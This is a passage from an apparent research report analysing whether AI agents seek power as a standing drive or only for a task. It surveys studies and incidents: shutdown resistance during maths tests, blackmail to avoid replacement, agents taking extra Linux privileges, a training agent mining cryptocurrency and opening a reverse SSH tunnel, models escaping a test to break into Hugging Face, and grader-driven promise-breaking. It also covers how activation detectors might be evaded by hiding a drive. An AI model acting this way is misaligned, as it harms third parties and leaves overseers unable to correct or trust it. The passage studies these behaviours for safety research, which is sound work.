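The last result is a real failure for the method, because outside simple games nobody can compute the best possible return, so regret has to be estimated. With only three chests among ten keys, the agent was unlikely to reach a high score by chance. Suppose that 2.5 was possible in such a maze, but the agent had never done better than 1.2 and now averaged 1.0. The estimated regret, its best score minus its average, would be 0.2, while the true regret would be 1.5. A maze with plenty of chests, where the agent's best was 2.6 and its average 2.3, would have an estimated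 regret of 0.3 and so seem more worth practising. In this game, the adversary using such estimates did not choose distinguishing mazes unusually often.

An agent that has always hoarded may never have shown how well it could do without hoarding, so evidence of its failure may be missing. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing regret estimates still failed to identify challenging levels. It proposes a better measure and tests it for general performance.

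An adversary also needs access to the right situations. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, so it had nothing to amplify when the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes. When the researchers allowed edits to the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing mazes even though the original mix contained none.

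Choosing situations by low score alone does not work. When the researchers tried this in the cheese game, the adversary mostly chose mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, so the agent had nothing to learn from them. Impossible jobs on the cluster would likewise teach an agent little about when to stop reserving hours.

### Which goal an agent learns when both fit

When training leaves room for both goals, small details can determine which one an agent learns. In one of the 2025 games, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, and the researchers varied how prominent the dish was in the agent's input. When the dish was no more prominent than the cheese, even ordinary training was somewhat robust with few mazes that separated the cheese from the dish. Agents became much more likely to pursue the dish when it took up several input channels and the cheese only one.

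Longer training helped a little in this game. When one maze in a thousand was distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. This would be expected from the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. When distinguishing mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

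The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 small agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Many learned one goal and then another, and these agents still placed some value on the first goal's features, even when the second goal had none of them. Shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour.

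A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises both equally until the present goal is worth 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black ring, black and ring rise to 2, and nothing lowers red or cross. If the next goal is instead a black cross, the shape already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 to each feature, leaving cross at 3, black at 1 and red at 2.

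Something similar could happen to an agent that learned early to value spare resources. Later tasks in which those resources didn't affect the reward would leave this preference unchanged, and only tasks that penalised hoarding would weaken it. But Brown and Young used one kind of small network and trained each agent only once. Their results also suggest that the order of training explains only a small part of the differences between agents' preferences.

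### From keys to money and access rights

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to large language models. Keys in these experiments only open chests, so an agent attached to keys would be context-bound by this report's definitions, because its attachment would not apply outside such mazes. None of the experiments tested whether an agent that over-collected one kind of tool would go on to seek another.

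Money and access rights have many more uses than keys, so training will contain fewer situations in which they are useless. This may make α smaller and leave more room for a proxy. But a general drive for power requires a concept that covers many different things, whereas an agent can learn to collect keys by recognising a single shape.

The agents in these games were also small networks that learned from scratch, with no prior information that a key is useless without a lock. Pretraining gives a language model this information before reinforcement learning begins, which may make the intended goal easier to learn. Still, it does not always prevent the mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers. When given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to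 ask from the examples in its prompt, not from reinforcement learning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent was also influenced by objects that looked like goals but served no purpose.

Needless tool calls are a closer parallel, since they can arise from reinforcement learning itself. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training that rewarded only correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool use from 2.2 turns to 6.8. Trained models made more calls than the researchers estimated a correct answer could reasonably require. Calling a tool gives a model little lasting power, but the result shows how a model can learn to use a helpful means more than it needs to when training doesn't penalize overuse.

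Developers can create distinguishing situations by penalizing the use of unneeded resources. *Spurious Tool Use* does this for tools by having a second language model judge whether each call was necessary and penalizing those that were not. The penalty has to be well timed. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), strong penalties early in training can discourage a model from trying tools at all, so it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. A cluster agent penalized too heavily for using hours at the start might similarly never discover that long jobs need them.

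Someone also has to notice which situations are missing from training. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes practitioners who repeatedly read logs of a model's failures and redesign its training environment by hand. They would catch an agent that hoarded hours if it failed its jobs, but probably not if it finished them.

Regret-based training could automate some of this work, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes training environments as programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and the gap between its scores with and without the hint is an estimate of regret. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight benchmarks than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. The team aimed to improve capabilities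 and did not test for goal misgeneralization.

Hints might be a poor way to find a standing drive. If the cluster agent wrongly thinks a job will overrun, a hint that it won't would raise the agent's score, and the gap would reveal the mistake. But an agent that wants the hours anyway would reserve them with or without the hint, and its score would be equally low both times. The method would then measure no regret, and nothing would lead it to produce more jobs of that kind.

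All these remedies assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and accept that real rewards may be wrong in these corner cases. An example adapted from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how bad the results can be. Suppose a finished project is worth 20, but a new one arrives about once in 100 days. Each project requires one day of holding a large reserve, which subtracts 1, and another day to complete. An agent that takes each project as it comes earns 19 every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

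Now suppose the developers mistakenly add 1 point for each day the agent holds the reserve, instead of subtracting 1. Taking projects as they come now scores about 0.21 a day, while holding the reserve forever scores 1 a day. The best policy under this reward is therefore never to finish a project, although that policy scores −1 a day under the intended reward. Better training would only bring the agent closer to that policy, and an adversary using the same reward would treat finishing projects as the failure to correct.

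## Do today's language-model agents seek power that serves no task?

Knowing what a key is for does not always stop a language model from collecting a useless one.

### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on a grid of walls and open squares. The agent saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

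The researchers then removed the door but kept the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although its instructions were to take as few steps as possible. Only about 3% of its moves left the shortest route, but 75% of those went towards the key. A random wrong move might go towards the key about half the time, so the 75% suggests some attraction to the key, but not an overwhelming one.

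In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Taking the key added no steps, so even a slight preference for it could determine which route the agent took.

The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations the model formed in training. Finding a key usually means progress in a game, and the model does not consistently suppress that association when its task does not require one. This is closer to a triggered habit than to a standing drive. The model had never earned reward for collecting keys on these grids, so the test does not show reinforcement turning a means into an end.

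The prompt may have encouraged the mistake too. It explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it could open the door. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, so it might have fetched the key without checking whether there was a door. Some of its wrong moves probably came from misreading the grid. On grids without keys, the researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it located the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been correct on that estimated map.

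Even without these problems, a key would be a poor stand-in for power here, as it was in Keys and Chests, because it has only one use.

### Spare access on a Linux machine

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for power-seeking in a more familiar sense. They had seven language models administer a Linux computer inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They defined power-seeking as any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model setting up secure remote login might also add its own login key so it can get back in later.

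Seven models each worked through the same ten tasks in a row, ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another language model, acting as a judge, read the logs and flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%.

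The judge could recognise blatant cases. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and carry on despite signals to stop, the judge flagged all 40 runs. It may have missed subtler cases. The researchers checked only a sample of the tasks it had not flagged, and had tuned it to ignore unneeded administrator commands where these were standard practice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, however, is probably too high. The model could see the names of all the upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it would start the next without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the name. Azarm and colleagues concluded that some of the behaviour the judge had flagged was due to hallucination or lack of ability rather than strategy. Based on the corrected rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases, and the other six models average only about 0.7%.

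The researchers created the four conditions by giving two warnings separately, together or not at all. One warning was a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The other was a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

| Condition | Tasks flagged, out of 700 | Rate before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning | 14 | 2.00% |
| Termination threat only | 7 | 1.00% |
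| Notice about shortcuts only | 15 | 2.14% |
| Both | 15 | 2.14% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If the models had a strong drive to survive, we would expect the threat to raise the rate, but there is no sign that it did.

Some models changed in ways the averages don't show. Under threat, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair failed tasks much more often, openly stating that it wanted to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues treat this as self-preservation. But a conscientious administrator with a pass mark to meet would also repair failed tasks, and Opus 4.6 never gave itself extra privileges or hid what it was doing.

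Task difficulty made more of a difference. The rate of power-seeking was 8.7% when a model took 16 to 20 turns on a task, and 1.0% when it took five or fewer. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for differences between tasks, so it does not come only from a few tasks that are both hard and tempting. We should expect roughly this pattern if the models seek power as a means, since a stuck agent has more use for extra access than one that is nearly finished. A standing drive for power would not obviously produce this difference.

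This evidence is weaker than it looks. Longer runs give a model more opportunities to overstep, and needless actions make runs longer. Within individual models, the link was significant only for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini's hallucinations might explain the link in its case.

The condition with neither warning still gave models other reasons to seek power, so it does not measure intrinsic propensity in the sense used here, although Azarm and colleagues describe it that way. They deliberately chose tasks in which extra power seemed useful but was not necessary, and leaving out the threat removed only one reason to seek it. Suppose administrator access would raise a model's chance of passing a test by 0.05, and the model treats breaking the rules as a loss of 0.03. It would take the access even if it placed no value on access for its own sake (w = 0).

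The tasks in which the models took no extra access are more informative. A model with a strong standing drive for power should take extra access whether or not it helps, but these models took it in about one task in seventy. That counts against a strong drive for the kinds of power on offer and, at least over short periods, against frequent power-seeking as a means to other goals. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, which leaves little time for accumulated access to become useful.

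These rates exclude resistance to goal modification, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Partway through a run, they sent the model an alert with an instruction to abandon its task and a verification code that had appeared in the original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts.

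The models' stated reasons were mostly about whether the alert was genuine. Opus 4.6 argued that an attacker must have copied the code, because the alert arrived as a user message rather than a system message. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. A careful human administrator might have had similar doubts, so these refusals don't show that the models wanted to keep control.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

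Unclear instructions are also central to a 2025 dispute about whether language models resist shutdown. Staying on is a way of keeping power, since a model that is off cannot affect anything.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade told the model that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

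If a model resists shutdown only because it is trying to finish the problems, making clear that it need not finish them removes its reason to resist, but would not remove a drive to stay on. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately issued the command that would shut it down, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

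| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. They complied every time the shutdown came after the task.

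In that final condition, which resembles the last task described earlier, the model had already submitted its answers, so staying on served no task it had been given. It never resisted shutdown in 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance in this setting is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in the three models.

A perfect record of compliance is weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying in operation than against a strong one. Suppose a model places value w on staying in operation and value d on obeying a clear instruction. It will comply whenever d is larger than w, so a perfect record shows only that w is smaller than d. Google DeepMind likewise allows that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment is too noisy to measure.

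The threat of replacement should have brought out such a preference only if the model treated the threat as real. In the original setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs. In the smaller number of runs that violated an advance instruction, the figure was 89%. One reader suggested that reasoning models act as though a hidden grader were about to score them, as in training. If so, evading the shutdown would be a habit tied to situations that look like tests.

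Google DeepMind's wording was more effective than Palisade's when the team tried both in the same environment. It also included instructions for complying. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did nothing, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted longest in Palisade's experiments, so it is unclear whether the wording would have worked on it. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

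Readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed about what to conclude from the effect of clearer instructions. One thought the models had recognised that staying on is useful for many goals, but had not found this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. On this view, an instruction about shutdown suppresses one result of that reasoning without changing the reasoning itself. The reader guessed that such an instruction would not, for example, stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

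In reply, another commenter distinguished a narrow form of the reasoning, in which a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from doing its current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The commenter thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain all the results. The first reader had meant only the narrow form, and expected models to apply it to more and more tasks as they reasoned further. Both therefore explained the experiments as context-bound power-seeking, without a standing drive.

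### Blackmail without an assigned goal

The behavior in some of Anthropic's 2025 experiments is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In the best-known one, which Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional company emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models in this line of research, and that models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information.

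In one variant, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most still used blackmail. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

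This experiment gives the most support to a standing drive of all those covered here. But an agent that expects more work has an instrumental reason to stay in operation, even without a current task. The scenario also gave the models a threat, a secret and a deadline, a familiar combination in stories. And a model could want to survive without wanting money or access rights.

Fortune also describes a study in which models disabled shutdown and copied out weights to keep other models running, against their instructions. Keeping another model running doesn't obviously add to a model's own power, so the behavior fits neither hypothesis neatly.

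### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In all these experiments, researchers created the temptation. A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba came across an unplanned case.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent built mainly for software work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach the internal network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred, and their timing matched episodes of reinforcement learning in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

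The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a protected network to an outside computer, which can then use it to enter the network.

No prompt called for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it, so it first looks like power-seeking that serves no task. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. That phrase leaves the motive unclear, because "instrumental" implies that the actions were a means to some goal, while "side effect" implies that the agent wasn't aiming at them. The account of the incident doesn't quote any of the agent's reasoning.

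Press reports suggested motives for ROME's crypto mining that the team's account of the incident doesn't establish. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks, which would make the mining context-bound. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent that had gone rogue and started a side hustle, which sounds more like an intrinsic drive.

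Mining would be an odd choice for a coding agent, because coins earned during an episode could hardly help it pass that episode's tests. The agent might instead have been reproducing something from its training text, since intruders who get into cloud servers often use them for mining. Reinforcement learning also makes agents try many different actions, and over many episodes some of those will be strange. Some online commentators thought the cause might be an employee's own mining code or a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the agent reads.

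It would help to know whether episodes with mining earned more reward than others, and whether mining became more common during training. If those episodes earned more, training was reinforcing the mining, however it started. The team reports only that the violations recurred intermittently over multiple runs, with no clear pattern in time.

So the ROME case is poor evidence about motive. But if the team's account is right, an agent in training has already found a way to reach an outside computer, as the AI in Turner's strong case does.

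### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Fable 5.2

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments with much more capable ones. Some of the evidence about the newer models comes from real incidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safety refusals deliberately weakened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They collected login credentials and moved through the company's internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI said the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test and broke in to get the answers.

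This was serious power-seeking, but it served a task. The models were trying to get a high score, much like the models in the reward-hacking experiments, and using another company's credentials happened to be a way to get one. The incident therefore fits context-bound power-seeking well and can be explained without a standing drive for power. OpenAI believes its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incident, and says it has since trained a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to respect safety restrictions more reliably.

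OpenAI's system card for Astra reports the model's safety tests. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take excessive access, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But in independent tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

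Better obedience would explain the fall from 48% to 0% whatever the model values, just as it could explain perfect compliance with shutdown. The fall could also have happened because the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, noted that Astra more often showed awareness that it was being evaluated. In a comment quoted by the publication Transformer, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

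Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses "pervasive" misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context, a distinction close to the one between a standing drive and context-bound power-seeking. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about very unlikely. It considers the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low, but acknowledges that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A strong standing drive would presumably count as pervasive, though the category covers much more than power-seeking.

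In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic raised the rating because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change doesn't mean Anthropic had found a drive for power.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. The company had seen deceptive and power-seeking behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was better, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model, Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier ones. The company also thinks that the models rationalise bad behaviour because they do not want to think of themselves as bad, which resembles the motivated reasoning in Turner's strong case. But a business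 can profit from power over its suppliers or competitors, so the models may seek power in this simulation only to do well at it.

These ups and downs make it risky to predict a model's behaviour from its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November. None of the results above covers Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4.

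### What could explain each result without a standing drive

Few of these results come from unfamiliar work in which power was useless, where a standing drive would show most clearly.

| Result | Did the power have a use? | Explanation without a standing drive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B takes a key with no door | No | Keys go with progress in games |
| Models take extra access in SysAdmin | Usually some | A way through a hard task, or an error |
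| Models evade shutdown during maths problems | Yes, to finish them | Unclear priorities |
| Models blackmail with no assigned goal | Perhaps for later work | Poor reasoning, or suspicion of the set-up |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency | None known | A familiar script, or a chance action |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes, to get test answers | Pursuit of a high score |

Context-bound power-seeking has somewhat better support. It fits the break-in, the higher rates on harder tasks and the effect of clearer instructions. But a model that also had a weak intrinsic drive for power would have produced nearly the same results. In SysAdmin and in the shutdown tests with clear instructions, taking or keeping power meant breaking a rule or disobeying a request, so a model's obedience could have hidden the drive. Only the key was useless for the task and could be taken without disobeying,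 and it is the least like power of everything in the table.

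## Which kind of power-seeking is harder to detect and remove?

Obedience can hide a drive for power, so developers who see an agent stop taking extra hours can't tell whether it has lost the motive or just cares more about obeying. They can learn more by changing its situation and checking whether the power-seeking continues. Here, power-seeking is robust to the extent that it persists through four changes: the agent gets a new task, its developers correct its final goal, someone tells it to stop, and power stops being useful at all.

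### Four changes and what survives them

| Change | Standing drive | Triggered habit | Fresh reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, unfamiliar task | Persists | Stops | Persists if power helps |
| Corrected final goal | Persists unless the correction covers power itself | Persists on familiar jobs | Persists if the new goal benefits from power |
| Instruction to stop | Stops if obedience matters more | May persist on familiar jobs | Stops if obedience matters more |
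| Power loses all benefit | Persists | Persists on familiar jobs | Stops |

The cluster example showed that an agent that seeks power out of habit stops doing so on a new task, even when power would help, but continues on familiar jobs where power has become useless. An agent that reasons afresh about each task seeks power in the first case and not in the second.

Suppose the developers discover that the cluster agent has been trying to finish as many jobs as possible, however poor the results, and they retrain it to aim for accurate results. If the agent has a standing drive for spare hours, that drive remains, because the retraining replaces only its other final goal, finishing jobs. A habit of acquiring hours also remains, because it never depended on the goal. An agent that reasons afresh now considers what accurate results require, and may well conclude that it needs more hours. Correcting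 the goal ends this agent's power-seeking only if power does little to help it achieve the new goal.

The effect of an instruction depends on how much the agent values obedience. With the earlier figures, the agent that reasons afresh values extra hours at 0.20 on an ordinary job, and the agent with a standing drive values them at 0.30. If obeying is worth 0.25 to both, an order to stop works only on the first agent. If obeying is worth 0.35, both stop and look alike. When the extra hours are useless, the agent with the drive values them at only 0.05, so even a weak inclination to obey conceals the drive. A habit might also survive an order if the agent doesn't connect the order with a routine it follows without deliberating.

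The standing drive is the most robust of the three on this measure. The habit is hard to change but appears in a narrow range of situations. Fresh reasoning can lead to power-seeking in many situations, but whether it does depends on what power is useful for at the time.

### Two motives behind the same reservation

Turner argues that the usual kinds of feedback don't distinguish the wrong motive from the right one, so training may not remove the wrong one. Outcome supervision rewards results, such as code that passes its tests. Process supervision rewards how the agent works, such as whether its code looks well written. An agent that wants power for itself and an agent that wants it briefly for the assigned task both reserve the hours, so rewarding the reservation might reinforce either motive.

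Process supervision seems more promising because a reviewer can also read the agent's written reasoning. However, penalising the sentence "more hours are always good to have" would discourage the agent from writing it, but perhaps not from acting on it. The AI in Turner's strong case would be even harder to correct, because it sincerely writes that its spare copies are for the user.

Penalising every reservation isn't a solution either, because Turner wants an AI to gain power for its user when the user's task calls for it. The feedback therefore has to depend on why the agent reserves the hours.

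### Feedback on internal activations

Turner's suggestion was to base part of the reward on the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it processes an input. Turner called this "computational supervision" but did not set out a method. In a simple version, the developers would build a detector that reads the activations and gives a score m between 0 and 1 for how strongly the agent seems to want power for itself. They would then replace the ordinary reward R with

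R − λ · m

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose R is 1 for a finished job and λ is 0.5.

| What leads the agent to reserve the hours | Detector's score | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates that the job will overrun | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| It wants the hours for themselves, in a form the detector recognises | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| It wants the hours for themselves, in a form the detector misses | 0.1 | 0.95 |

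Outcome supervision would give all three a reward of 1. The new reward improves on this by penalising the drive that the detector recognises, but it doesn't reward an honest estimate of the overrun more than a drive that the detector misses. If hiding the drive takes a smaller change to the network than removing it, training may well hide it.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, gives some reason to think that training could hide a power-seeking motive without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Their result concerns facts about cybersecurity, and a motive might behave differently, but it does show that a model can stop displaying knowledge in tests while keeping it.

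The detector could also react to the wrong thing, such as any thought about resources, and penalise an agent for noticing that a long job needs more hours. And once developers train against a detector, a low score is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't seek power, since the agent may have learned to produce low scores. They would need a second detector that isn't used in training, preferably one that works differently.

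### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Changing a model's beliefs can also help tell apart motives that produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

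The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and users wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate what they read.

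Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions. If a model's style changes whenever the grader's supposed preference changes, the model is following the grader over the users.

The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. For example, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions.

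The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and chose the users' style. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four main coding tests.

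Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between two copies in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the model believes the grader favours it, and R₂ is the rate when it believes the grader favours the opposite. The logarithms matter because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

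The team then tested a choice between honesty and success. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and the other set reversed these preferences. The last column below applies the formula to the reported rates.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
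|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its usual rate, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

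Reward hacking also had a large effect on gpt-oss-120b. The researchers compared the ordinary model with a version that had learned to cheat on its tasks. On short Python problems, the average gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favour. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Yudelson and Ivanov had found almost no wider misbehaviour after teaching the same two base models to cheat. The findings are compatible because a model can learn to give more weight to its grader without becoming malicious.

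The test used by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants approval so that nobody will modify it, because both would follow the grader. They also treat reward-seeking as something that may appear on some kinds of input and not on others. So the study shows how to separate two motives that produce identical behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the drive for reward is intrinsic or context-bound.

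### What the same test for power would need

A test for power-seeking would change the model's beliefs about whether power is useful. One copy of the cluster agent would learn from invented documents that extra hours help jobs finish. The other would learn that every job now runs until it is done and that leftover hours have no later use. Both could then reserve extra hours for a small penalty.

A large gap between the copies is reassuring here, because it means that the agent takes hours only when it believes they help. In the results for reward-seeking, by contrast, a large gap reveals the motive. Suppose the first copy takes hours in 95% of cases. If the second copy takes them in 3%, the agent is probably reasoning afresh about whether they help. If the second copy takes them in 80%, something other than usefulness explains most of its reservations.

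If the second copy still reserves hours, the cause might be a standing drive, but it might also be a failure to apply the new belief. Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled the documents' claims in some settings. Testers could ask the second copy to advise a colleague on whether to reserve hours. If it tells the colleague not to bother and then reserves hours for itself, ignorance of the claims is a poor explanation. Testers would also need to try both copies on unfamiliar work, to rule out a habit triggered by familiar tasks.

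The documents would have to leave unchanged what the agent thinks it is allowed to do. An agent that reads that spare hours are useless may infer that its operators don't want it to hold any, much as the earlier model inferred its leaders' preferences from European law. It might then refuse the hours out of obedience, which would hide any drive to acquire them. To avoid this, the documents could say that the operators don't mind whether the agent holds spare hours.

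Power is also a harder concept to target than a grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has reason to form clear concepts of its grader, its users and its developers. An agent may not use a single concept of power when making decisions, so the test would have to offer money, passwords and influence as well as hours. Offering an item that confers no power, such as a decorative badge, would show whether the agent just tends to collect things.

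As with reward-seeking, the researchers should first try the method on models whose motives they know. They could train one model to value resources for their own sake and another to seek resources only when useful, then check that the test distinguishes the two models. One advantage over prompting is that training on documents might give an agent a lasting belief that it will have no further tasks, which is difficult to achieve in conversation.

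### How much monitors can read

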